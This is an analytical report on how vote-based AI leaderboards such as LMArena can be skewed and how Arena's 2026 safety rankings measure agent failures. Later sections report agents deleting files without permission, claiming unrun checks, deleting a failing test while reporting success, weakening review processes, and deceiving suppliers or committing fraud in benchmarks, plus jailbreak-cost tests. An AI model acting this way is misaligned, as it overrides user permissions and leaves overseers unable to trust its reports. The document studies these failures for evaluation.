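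LMArena is right that new votes remove the gain from luck. In the example, they would remove the 9 points and leave the 36, which measure how much voters prefer the winning variant. That result is fair in a popularity ranking, but in a safety ranking it is fair only if voters prefer safer answers.

### More battles and more data

Testing many variants also gives a developer more of the site's data. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt LMArena sends to the model. The *Leaderboard Illusion* team received 5.9% of the site's prompts when it tested one variant and 19.4% when it tested three. Companies whose models run on someone else's servers could request only a fifth of the data from their models' battles.

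The team estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while all 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. This was partly because some models appeared more often. Google's and OpenAI's busiest models each took part in 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. These daily figures are rough, because OpenAI's comes from a sample of 100 battles taken a day after GPT-4.5 came out, and picking each company's highest figure favours companies with many models. Because LMArena reweights the votes, frequent appearances don't directly raise a model's score, but they do give its developer more data.

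Old data is useful because visitors repeat prompts. In January, they repeated word for word 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere's models had received in December 2024. To estimate how much a developer could gain from such data, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. It compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge.

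| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge stayed about the same or declined slightly. The copies had learned to answer Arena-style prompts in a way that GPT-4o judged better, though the experiment did not test whether human voters would agree.

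Removing models from battles can also distort the ranking. Between 3 March and 23 April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost no battles, but LMArena's code listed only 47 as retired. Retirement affected 88% to 89% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones.

A retired model's score depends on the prompts that were common when it was active. The team simulated this with four models and two kinds of task, where model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. Battles began mostly with the first task and shifted towards the second. Retiring D halfway changed the order of the models, because D missed most of the battles on the second task, where it was stronger. The win rates were invented, so the simulation can't show how much retiring models has affected the real ranking. A safety ranking would have the same problem if a new way of tricking models became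 popular after some of them had retired, since their scores would not reflect it.

### What LMArena conceded and disputed

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants before release, and to publicly mark the models it had retired. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score would be "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

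LMArena disputed most of the paper's other claims:

| Claim, as LMArena describes it | LMArena's reply | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing was an unstated policy | It published its rules on unreleased models on 1 March 2024 | The rules were public, but LMArena agreed to say more clearly that they allow several variants |
| Large companies got special treatment | Any developer may test as many models as capacity allows, and Cohere tested nine, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI | This doesn't address Meta's 27, and Cohere entered several of its own for the study |
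| Private testing can add over 100 points | Luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests, and this fades with new votes | Correct about luck, but variants can also differ in how much voters like them |
| Identical models get substantially different scores | The confidence intervals overlap | Both are true, and the gap was still wide enough to hold four other models |
| Open models receive only 8.8% of the data | The figure is 40.9% when it includes open-weight models | The paper's own figures for both kinds of open model add up to 38.6% |
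| Arena data can improve performance on Arena by 112% | The test used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge | Correct, so the gain with human voters is unknown |

In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison objected that LMArena's first public replies had avoided the question of cherry-picking. LMArena had stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases, but this policy also hides the scores of the variants the developer tested and didn't release. Willison wanted a footnote for each leading model listing how many variants its developer had tested and all their scores.

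### What the 2026 policy allows

Arena's listing policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, would rule out a repeat of the Maverick episode in its original form. A developer that wants a score at launch, before a model is generally available, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The model must become public within two weeks of the score. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

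Developers may still test several variants under codenames, see the scores privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. The policy doesn't require the developer or Arena to publish the number of variants or their scores. It also sets no fixed limit on the number of variants, although *The Leaderboard Illusion* had suggested allowing three at a time. Every battle must include at least one public model, and up to four in five battles may include an unreleased one.

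Any model that a developer first tested anonymously now gets a "preliminary" score until it has "enough" new votes. The policy covers more models than the 2025 promise did, but it doesn't specify how many votes are enough or whether the old votes still count. If they do, the 20 points gained by luck from 1,200 old votes would shrink to 7.5 after 2,000 new ones instead of disappearing. The developer would also have its higher score on launch day, when the score gets the most attention.

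The 2026 policy leaves two further gaps that matter for safety. A developer may choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a public model receives on Arena, and doesn't have to give other users the same one. Those instructions can change how readily a model refuses. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* also required the service behind a listed model to stay unchanged while the model was on the leaderboard. The 2026 policy has no such requirement, so a developer could make its model more permissive after Arena had ranked it.

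### Income from the companies it ranks

Arena supports itself by selling evaluations to businesses, developers and the labs whose models it ranks, according to its FAQ. It also has outside investors, and Zhang of Contrary Research lists $100 million in seed funding.

Arena defends itself against suspicions of bias by pointing to anonymous voting, open ranking code and the part of its data that it publishes. It has also said it treats all models the same. Its FAQ doesn't directly address whether payment can affect a score. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* argues that any sign that customers could buy a better rank would make Arena's product less valuable, because Arena sells the same kind of evaluation that produces its public ranking.

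This is a good reason to think Arena wouldn't alter votes for a customer. But a company could still benefit if paying Arena got it more private tests or more data. The policy limits private testing by the system's capacity and doesn't specify how Arena divides that capacity between paying customers and others. Outsiders could check whether customers get more tests if Arena published how many each company ran and whether it was a customer.

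### Tuning refusals to win votes

No published study appears to have tested whether developers adjust their models' refusals to rank higher on voting sites. Research on how people vote suggests that such adjustments could raise a model's ranking, even if nobody intended to make the model less safe.

Suppose a developer tests several variants that differ only in how often they refuse dangerous prompts, and voters pick the answer they like better. In Pasch's data, each ethical refusal lost a model about a third of a win, so a variant that refused 60% of the prompts would score about 70 points higher than one that refused 90%. Pasch found a smaller penalty on flagged prompts, so the real gap might be narrower. With a standard error of 10 points per variant, the more permissive variant would usually score higher even if the gap were half as large. A developer that just released its best-scoring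 variant would therefore tend to release a more permissive one.

If voters were asked which answer was safer, they might favour the cautious variant. The developer could then gain votes by improving what voters can see, such as by adding a sympathetic opening or a helpline number to each refusal. These additions may benefit someone in distress, but they don't change how often the model gives harmful help. The developer might also gain votes by replacing open refusals with vague answers that hide what they leave out, since participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment preferred such answers.

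Fewer refusals can also make a model better. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Meta said it wanted to reduce political bias, and refusing to discuss a political question rarely protects anyone. Voters would probably reward this change, but they might equally reward a model for refusing fewer requests for help with fraud.

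### Rules that would limit it

A rule that voters must test the released version would prevent a developer from showing them a special model. For safety rankings, the rule would have to cover the whole product, including the system prompt and any filters that block harmful answers. The rule wouldn't stop a developer from giving everyone a model tuned for approval, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update.

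Disclosing every variant would let readers estimate how much of a score was luck. A safety site could also publish each variant's harmful-compliance rate, measured without votes. Readers could then see if a developer had released the variant voters liked best even though it gave harmful help twice as often as the others. But developers who had to publish their failures might do less public testing, and so learn about needless refusals later. A limit of three variants would be less intrusive and would cut the gain from luck in the earlier example from 20 points to 8.

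Keeping prompts secret would make it harder to train a model on the test, but when a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can see each prompt as soon as the site uses it. A site could instead keep writing new dangerous prompts that are as difficult as the old ones, and compare how the model handles each set. If the model refuses 95% of the old prompts but only 70% of the new ones, it has probably learned the test.

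## How few votes decide the top places

First place can depend on a handful of votes even when nobody has rigged any and no developer has picked the best-scoring of several variants. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking's leader. (This team, at MIT and IBM, is not the Huang and colleagues who simulated vote rigging.) In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, was enough.

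### Finding the votes that matter

The team uses a statistical tool called an influence function to estimate the effect of each vote separately, because testing every possible set of removals would be infeasible. There are more than 10^194 ways to pick 57 votes, a tenth of a percent, out of 57,477.

For a single model the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a model lost a battle that the Bradley–Terry formula gave it a chance p of winning. Removing that loss subtracts p from its predicted wins and nothing from its actual wins, so its score has to rise until the two totals match again, as they must in the best fit. If the other models' scores stay the same, the rise is about

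p / Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ), summed over all the model's battles

For a model with 2,000 battles and an average pₙ(1 − pₙ) of 0.2, the sum is 400. Removing a loss to an opponent it is expected to beat 90% of the time adds 0.9/400 to its score, which is 0.4 rating points. Removing a loss to an equal adds 0.2 points, and removing a win over the weak opponent lowers its score by only 0.04. Upsets therefore matter most, but removing even two of them changes the score by less than one point, so two votes can overturn only a tiny lead.

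Huang and colleagues start with the two closest models on either side of a boundary, such as the one between first and second place. They estimate how removing each vote would change the gap between the two models, and pick the votes that would close it fastest. Then they delete those votes and refit all the scores. They report a change in ranking only if the new fit confirms it, and it confirmed a change of leader in all nine datasets they tried. The search can miss votes that matter only in combination, so fewer deletions might be enough to change the ranking.

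### Two upsets

Both deleted votes were defeats of OpenAI's GPT-4-0125-preview by much weaker models. One visitor had asked how to make Python classes that people could install, and preferred an answer from Vicuna-13B that broke off before the end. The other, a student, wanted ideas for C++ projects and preferred a list from StripedHyena-Nous-7B that had little to do with C++. Without these defeats, GPT-4-0125-preview overtook its sister model, GPT-4-1106-preview. (The paper is inconsistent about which of them led at first, but deleting a model's defeats would help it, not hurt it.)

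Tamara Broderick, the senior researcher, suggested in MIT News' *Study* (2026) that such voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or not known which answer was better. But the search selects for surprising results, so it would find odd-looking votes in any large dataset. Defeats by the same opponents on prompts other than these two would have had the same effect, because the formula doesn't factor in what a battle was about.

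| Ranking | Who judged | Votes or games | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | public | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (interpreting images) | public | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | public | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (searching the web) | public | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
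| MT-bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | – | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Rankings based on AI judges' votes were no more robust overall than those based on people's votes. Changing the top places took more deleted votes with AI judges than with the public on Chatbot Arena, but fewer than with the experts on MT-bench.

MT-bench has 80 questions designed to separate models on skills such as maths, reasoning and writing, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues think the questions and the judges explain why its ranking was more robust. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) offers some support, finding that results for the same pairs of models varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-bench. Each MT-bench vote therefore carried more information.

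But MT-bench also ranks only six models, and a short list is likely to have wider gaps. Spacing clearly matters, because when Huang and colleagues removed the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data, changing the leader took 38 deleted votes instead of 2. With the second to fifth models removed, it took 63. That is still only 0.1% of the votes, far below MT-bench's share, so spacing at the very top probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

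Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, tested reversing votes as well as deleting them. Reversing three votes changed the leader in the Chatbot Arena data. Their search needed 5 deletions to do the same, while the earlier search needed 2. On WebDev Arena, theirs needed 179 and the earlier one 18, so the exact counts depend heavily on the method.

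The rest of the ranking changed much less. After the 30 most damaging reversals found, the rank correlation with the original order (Kendall's τ) was still about 0.985, which means only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models had switched order.

### Why a confidence interval doesn't show this

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which votes were collected, whereas worst-case removal measures how much the result depends on the votes that favour it most. The two can give very different impressions of how stable a ranking is. Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes in each of 100 trials. The top model stayed first in 77 trials on Chatbot Arena and in all 100 on every other ranking.

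More votes shrink the interval but don't eliminate the sensitivity to dropped votes. By the formula above, removing 1% of a model's votes, all of them losses to opponents it should beat 90% of the time, raises its score by 0.01 × 0.9/0.2 = 0.045, or about 8 points, whether it has 2,000 battles or 200,000. Its standard error is about 9 points with 2,000 battles and 0.9 with 200,000. With 200,000 battles, a 5-point lead is almost certainly not due to chance, yet removing less than 1% of one model's votes could still reverse it. The abstract of *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, a 2026 ICML keynote, also attributes the sensitivity to a weak signal relative to the noise, and adds that the sensitivity does not disappear as data accumulates.

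A good defence of Arena is that near-ties ought to flip. If two models are equally good, no sound method would keep one above the other regardless of the votes. The two GPT-4 previews are an example. On 18 November 2026, each had more than 93,000 votes on Arena, and both still scored 1,313, with a margin of error of 4 points. Anyone who reads the intervals can tell without a deletion test that the order of two such models shouldn't be trusted.

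Huang and colleagues reply that rankings built from the intervals are sensitive too. Under the rule they tested, models share first place if no other model's interval lies entirely above theirs. Removing 29 votes from the Chatbot Arena data changed the group in first place, but only by adding another model. This is limited evidence of sensitivity, because any rule with a cut-off will have some model close to it.

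Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a harder test, in which the lower-ranked model had to finish above the higher-ranked one with no overlap between their intervals. This took 13 times as many changes on average. In the Chatbot Arena data, 19 deletions were enough, but they affected the boundary below 22nd place, not the top. So the defence largely succeeds for first place on Arena. The deletion test is more useful for a lead that looks secure. On WebDev Arena, one model held first place alone by the interval rule, but after removing 160 votes, or 1.5%, it no longer did.

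### The top of Arena's ranking in November 2026

Arena's text ranking of 18 November shows how closely the leading models are packed:

| Place | Developer | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Anthropic | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
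| 10 | Meta | 1,497 ± 5 | 26,806 | 4–21 |
| 24 | Moonshot | 1,485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |

The leader was 4 points ahead, and four days later the gap at the top was 7 points. If most of the leader's battles were against models of similar strength, removing one of its wins would lower its score by about 0.08 points, so removing about 50 would erase a 4-point lead. That is 1.2% of the leader's own votes but only 0.0005% of the nine million on the site. The second figure makes Arena look far more fragile than in 2024, mainly because the site now holds millions of votes on other models. The original study's 0.003% is also distorted by votes on other models. The share of the two models' own votes would be a fairer measure.

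About 9,500 direct votes give only an even chance of detecting a 7-point lead. For a 90% chance, Lee gives the number of decided votes needed as 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%. For a 7-point lead, that is about 26,000. Arena also publishes the ranking without ties, and comparing the vote counts suggests that about a quarter of the leading models' battles are ties. Settling the order by direct votes alone would therefore take about 34,000 battles between the two models, eight times the leader's total.

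### Votes that carry little information

The deletion studies don't consider whether individual votes are reliable. Zhao, Rush and Goyal's *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* examines what happens when some votes are bad. It distinguishes three kinds: apathetic votes, cast at random by people who don't care; adversarial votes, cast to promote a model; and arbitrary votes, cast in good faith on questions where neither answer is clearly better.

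In one experiment, the same set of Arena votes was treated as correct, and 10% of them were then replaced with bad votes to see how the ranks of three small open models changed. When the replacements were random, Llama 2 13B rose from 39th place to 34th, Mistral 7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama 2 7B stayed in 21st. Random votes favour no particular model, so these opposite moves were probably chance among models with close scores. When the replacements were adversarial, all three models rose, by between 4 and about 10 places. Nobody knows the real share of apathetic voters on Arena, so the 10% is an assumption.

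To study arbitrary votes, the researchers recruited four computer science students who cared about the task, gave them clear guidelines and set no time limit. The students compared answers to questions such as how to improve the education system, rating them on five qualities, including reasoning and writing style. Agreement between the students ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was low even when one answer came from GPT-3.5 and the other from the much stronger GPT-4o.

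This result undermines the usual way of filtering out bad voters, which is to remove people who disagree with the rest. Conscientious voters also disagree on questions like these. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of the models instead, since people agree more about models than about single answers. But that requires many votes from each person, which few Arena visitors cast. They also suggest asking voters to give a reason, which would work for newcomers but would slow voting down.

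A Basque-language arena ran into the problem. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a 14-day event in which about 1,680 people cast 12,890 votes. The paper reports that the organisers' rewards increased participation but also attracted dishonest users who voted as often as they could to win them. Arena doesn't rely on such prizes, but the operators of a safety site short of votes might be tempted to offer them.

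### When careful models refuse the same prompts

Safety votes are likely to produce more near-ties than Arena's everyday traffic does. Suppose two careful models answer 1,000 dangerous prompts, with one vote on each. They refuse equally well on 960, and voters call those ties. On the other 40, voters prefer model A 24 times and model B 16 times. A leads by 3 rating points under the half-win rule, but B would lead if five of A's 24 voters had chosen B instead.

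The treatment of ties then affects A's lead more than the difference between the models does. If the site ignored ties, A would have 60% of the votes and lead by 70 points on the same evidence. Some voters may also pick a winner when they see no difference. If 5% of the voters who saw two equally good refusals picked one at random, they would add 48 meaningless votes to the 40 that reflect a real difference. Chance alone would typically give one model about 7 more of those 48 votes than the other, almost as large as A's lead of 8.

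The 40 disputed prompts would also be an unrepresentative sample, because models that all refuse to help with a bomb are likely to differ on borderline requests, such as one about the dose of a sedative. DICES suggests that people disagree about where the line between safe and unsafe falls, so first place could depend on which visitors happened to see these few dozen prompts.

Research on ordinary battles helps explain where ties come from. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30–40% of the battles in three arena datasets were ties. Ties were about 37% more likely on very easy prompts and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, while the closeness of the two models' ratings made little difference. Lee, by contrast, found ties concentrated among closely matched pairs. Both factors could produce ties on a safety site, because obviously dangerous requests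 are easy to refuse and the leading models may be close. On HUMAINE's safety question, the tie rate was 65%, partly because most of the conversations tested nothing dangerous.

A tie on an easy prompt shows only that both models could handle it. Tang and colleagues found that ratings generally predicted later battles, including draws, better when draws didn't change the ratings. The average improvement was between 0.5% and 3%, depending on the rating system. Leaving out the same number of battles at random didn't produce this improvement.

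Harder prompts would produce fewer ties. Lee proves that when every type of prompt is about equally informative, no way of distributing votes among them helps much. When a few types provide most of the information, it helps to run a small trial to find them and then use the remaining votes on them. This may well be true of safety. But a site that selects the prompts on which models differ will exaggerate how much they differ overall, so it would have to report how rare those prompts are.

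### Tiers in place of ranks

A site can group models into tiers to avoid claiming differences it hasn't established. One rule puts the leader in the top tier with every model whose interval overlaps the leader's, then repeats this from the highest-ranked model left. On Arena's list of 18 November, the top tier would hold three models and the second tier the next seven. It wouldn't work to add every model whose interval overlaps any other member's, because models that clearly differ would end up in the same tier. The first model's interval overlaps the third's, and the third's overlaps the eighth's, but the first is clearly ahead of the eighth.

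A small change in scores can also move a model between tiers. The third model belongs in the top tier because its interval overlaps the leader's by a single point. The overlap rule is also cautious, since it groups these two models together even though the leader is probably better. The gap between them is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 12 if their errors are independent. A site could publish intervals for the differences between models along with the tiers, and move a model only when a new result has lasted for several updates. Oyarhoseini and colleagues similarly recommend that when a ranking proves fragile, a site should report more cautiously, delay updates or collect more votes where they matter.

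Rank spreads matter most in small categories. In one of Arena's narrower rankings, the leading model has 1,022 votes and a rank spread from 1 to 13, while the second model's spread is only 1 to 9. With that many votes per model, a safety ranking could identify a large group of top models, but not the best one.

Two models in the same tier may not be equally safe. Lee warns that an inconclusive comparison often means too few votes, not equal models, and this matters more when failures are rare and serious. A model that gives dangerous help once in 200 requests would tie in almost every battle with one that does so once in 1,000. Rankings should therefore report the number of decided votes behind each tier and each model's harmful-compliance rate.

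A safety site could also use the deletion method to check its results before publishing them. The method lists the votes that a result depends on, and if there are only a few dozen, experts can read them all. They might find a mis-click, a borderline request on which people reasonably differ, or a dangerous answer that most voters missed.

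## Arena's 2026 safety rankings, made without votes

Arena published two safety rankings in 2026 and used votes for neither. Its Alignment Index, launched on 8 October, counts failures by agents doing ordinary work for the site's visitors. Its agent safety ranking, released on 3 December, measures how often agents carry out requests they should refuse.

### The Alignment Index

In Agent Mode, a visitor gives a task to a model that can run commands, search the web and write files. Arena examined 90,000 of these sessions across 27 models for three kinds of failure: unauthorized actions, such as deleting files without permission; deceptive completion, such as a model claiming to have run checks that it hadn't; and false attribution, or crediting a claim or decision to the wrong source. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models. Newer generations did better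 than older ones, but even leading models sometimes had significant failures.

An even split of 90,000 sessions gives each model about 3,300. If a model falsely claims to have finished the task in 2% of its sessions, the margin of error is about half a percentage point, which is small enough to distinguish the model from one that does so in 3%.

Arena had introduced its method for ranking agents in June. Each session draws its model at random, so no model gets easier tasks than another except by chance. Arena then takes several signals from the record of the session. Some come from the user, such as clicks on the approve and disapprove buttons, praise and complaints, and whether the user accepts a correction. Others come from the agent's work, such as how many commands it needs to recover from an error. For each signal, a model's score is

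effect of model m = average outcome with m − average outcome across all models

Suppose three agents falsely claim to have finished in 1%, 2% and 6% of sessions. The average is 3%, so the first agent is 2 points better than average, the second 1 point better and the third 3 points worse. Arena gives recent sessions more weight, scores each signal separately and then averages the scores.

If the Alignment Index combines its failures in the same way, a deleted folder counts no more than a misattributed quotation. Readers also need the failure rates, because a score measured against the average can't show whether the average is acceptable.

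Random assignment is still a large advantage over most studies of real use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026), of the research lab Transluce, searched 8,600 coding sessions for severe misbehaviour. In about 2% of sessions, the model seriously oversold its success, and in about 2% it evaded monitoring, for example by weakening a review process without permission. But each model had worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, so Zhang warns against comparing the models. A model that people mostly use for difficult repairs has more chances to fail than one they use for small edits.

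### Dangerous requests in a sandbox

The December ranking covers the opposite case, in which the user means harm. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the method. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations between people and AI models. The requests involved cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Fifteen open-weight models each ran every request five times, for a total of 3,675 runs per model. The runs took place in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no network connection or real accounts. Another AI model then graded whether each run had actually helped the user.

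The models helped in about 15% of runs on average. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small had the lowest harmful-compliance rate at 3.6%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash had the highest at 44.2%.

The test clearly separates the two safest models. Even if the five runs of a request always gave the same result, leaving only 735 independent results per model, the margins of error would be about 1.3 and 2 points. Votes on the same requests would be much less efficient. A voter who rejected the harmful run whenever exactly one of the two was harmful, and otherwise chose at random, would prefer Inkling to Kimi in 52.4% of battles. About 1,700 votes between those two models would be enough to distinguish that rate from an even split only half the time.

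Arena also reports how often a model helped in at least one of the five runs. The average rises to 28.8% on this measure, and M3.1 Flash's rate rises to 68.3%. These rates would rise even if no run influenced another, because five runs give a model more chances to help than one does. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that defences weaken when someone keeps asking, which is how 凤凰网 interprets it.

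The increase is smaller than it would be if all requests were equally likely to succeed. With a 44.2% chance in every run, M3.1 Flash would have helped at least once in five runs with 95% of the requests. It never helped with 32% of them, so its behaviour depends heavily on the request. The single-run rate describes the risk from someone who tries only once, while the five-run rate is more relevant to a fraudster who can try again.

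The models helped more often with fraud (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%). They helped in 26.9% of runs that began with a tool call and 2.1% of runs that began with a written reply. An overall rate of 15% implies that about half of all runs began with a tool call. In 29.5% of cases, a model started to act but eventually refused, and a voter who saw only the refusal would have judged those runs safe.

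A model that refused everything would come first, because all 735 requests should have been refused. An agent too weak to carry out a fraud could also do well, since the grader judges whether the run helped. Arena calls the ranking a preview and plans to test closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini in the same way.

### What the user of an agent sees

Checking an agent's work takes much more effort than judging a chat reply. In one week of Agent Mode, Arena counted an average of about 16.5 tool calls per session and roughly 1,000 lines of code per coding session. Most users handed over a whole job in their opening message. When agents left part of a job unfinished, they sometimes presented the result as complete when they could have pointed out the gap. Arena calls this "bluffing".

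One of Zhang's examples shows how easily a user could miss it. An agent had to update a set of software tests and couldn't convert one of them, so it deleted the test. It mentioned the deletion in its private reasoning, but in its summary it reported the tests as converted, with a green tick. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers worked with agents for two weeks. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the computer system contradicted the report.

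Voters could even reward such false reports. Suppose two agents each leave 10% of their tasks unfinished. The first always says so, while the second never does, and users notice only a quarter of the second agent's unfinished tasks. If voters prefer work that looks finished and otherwise choose at random, the second agent wins 53.75% of battles, which gives it a lead of 26 rating points. Arena's approve button has the same weakness, because a user who believes a false report will probably click it.

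A model may also be more honest in conversation than when it acts. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) took 159 scenarios from American court cases and gave 20 models the opportunity, but no instruction, to mislead someone in a business deal. In one scenario, the model could describe product tests as independent although the company had paid for them. The models recommended fraud in 3.0% of cases when they advised a user. The fraud rate was 14.7% when they drafted messages for a user to send and 21.4% when they acted directly. Votes on advice would therefore cover only the setting where fraud was rarest. Concealment was also more common than false statements, and voters are less likely to spot it.

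Some deception benefits the user, who then has no reason to complain. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. All three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments.

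Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were also among the best models on Arena's Alignment Index. The two results are compatible because a model can be faithful to its user and still cheat other people on the user's behalf. The failures that Arena describes mostly harm the person who assigned the task, while the failures in the other result harmed outsiders.

### One disaster in a hundred prompts

Even if voters notice every failure, a vote records only which answer lost. A model loses one battle for explaining how to make a poison, the same as it would for writing a dull poem.

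Suppose a model gives disastrous help on 1 prompt in 100, and voters always notice and choose the other answer. If the model wins 60% of its battles on the remaining 99 prompts, its overall win rate is 0.99 × 60% = 59.4%. That gives it a lead of about 66 rating points, compared with 70 without the disasters. Its developer could make up the difference by raising its win rate on the other prompts to 60.6%, perhaps just by making its answers a little livelier. The model would keep its lead until it gave disastrous help on one prompt in six.

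Collecting more votes wouldn't correct this ranking, because voters do prefer the model on most prompts. The disasters also barely change its win rate. It takes about 26,000 votes to have an even chance of telling 59.4% from 60%, and it would still be unclear why the model had lost the additional battles. A direct test needs only about 300 prompts from the same mix to have a 95% chance of catching at least one disaster, provided the grader recognises it.

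A site could give disastrous losses more weight than ordinary ones, but someone would first have to decide which losses were disastrous. The site would then be counting failures, as Arena's two safety rankings do.

### Three other definitions of safety

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December. The score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals. Four of its five tests are public. The fifth checks whether models still refuse when common adversarial techniques are used.

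The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer depends on judgment, and privacy, where it depends on context. Leaving these out avoids many of the disagreements that DICES recorded among raters, but it also excludes some of the questions on which public opinion would be most useful.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models without an added safety filter. An open-weight model could therefore be safer in a finished product than in these tests.

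Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses 17 benchmarks with private questions and reports results separately for each hazard. For chemical and biological weapons, it measures the chance that an attack gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt. Other benchmarks measure how often agents flatter users, follow instructions hidden in material they read, or cheat to complete ordinary tasks.

The third definition, used in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is the estimated amount an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", a reusable method that gets a model to help with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The nonprofit ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. Finding a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested cost 58 dollars, and finding one limited to cyberattacks cost 24.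 Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than 300 dollars. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, so FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for either would cost more than 14,000 dollars.

These amounts assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also warns that a model that withstands its attacks isn't necessarily secure.

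These definitions can rank the same models differently without any of them being wrong. A model that refuses every plain harmful request but can be beaten by one reusable trick could do well in Arena's sandbox and badly on FAR.AI's measure. A model that refuses everything would score very well on FAR.AI's measure, but Artificial Analysis would mark it down for refusing harmless requests.

### Whether the rankings agree

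Few models appear in more than one of these rankings, partly because developers release new versions often. The clearest comparison is between Gray Swan's results and Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks agents on task completion, users' praise and complaints, response to corrections and reliability with commands. The index measures how well agents serve and please their users, though it doesn't use pairwise votes. The table shows Arena's scores from 22 November alongside Gray Swan's failure rates, where lower is safer.

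| Model | Arena coding score | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,327 | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,313 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1,258 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1,229 | – | – | 18.6% |

Gray Swan's three measures put the first three models in the same order, with Astra safest, then Sol, then Neon. Arena's coding score puts Neon first, only 14 points ahead of Astra, although Neon cheated ten times as often. The scores for Neon and Hydrogen are preliminary. Across all four models, the coding order and the cheating order agree on four of the six pairs, when chance would give three.

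The rankings agree better when models are far apart. In Gray Swan's public contest in November, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%. On Arena's Coding Index, Terra ranked ninth and Nemotron 65th out of 69. A preference ranking may help identify some easily broken models near the bottom, but it is a poor guide to which leading model is safest.

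The vote-based text ranking supports the same conclusion as the Coding Index. On 18 November, Google held the top two places in the text ranking and OpenAI had no model in the top five, but OpenAI's models did better than Google's in every comparison the table allows. This is weak evidence, because Gray Swan's reports on Astra, Sol and Neon date from the same week and voters had probably had little time to judge these models.

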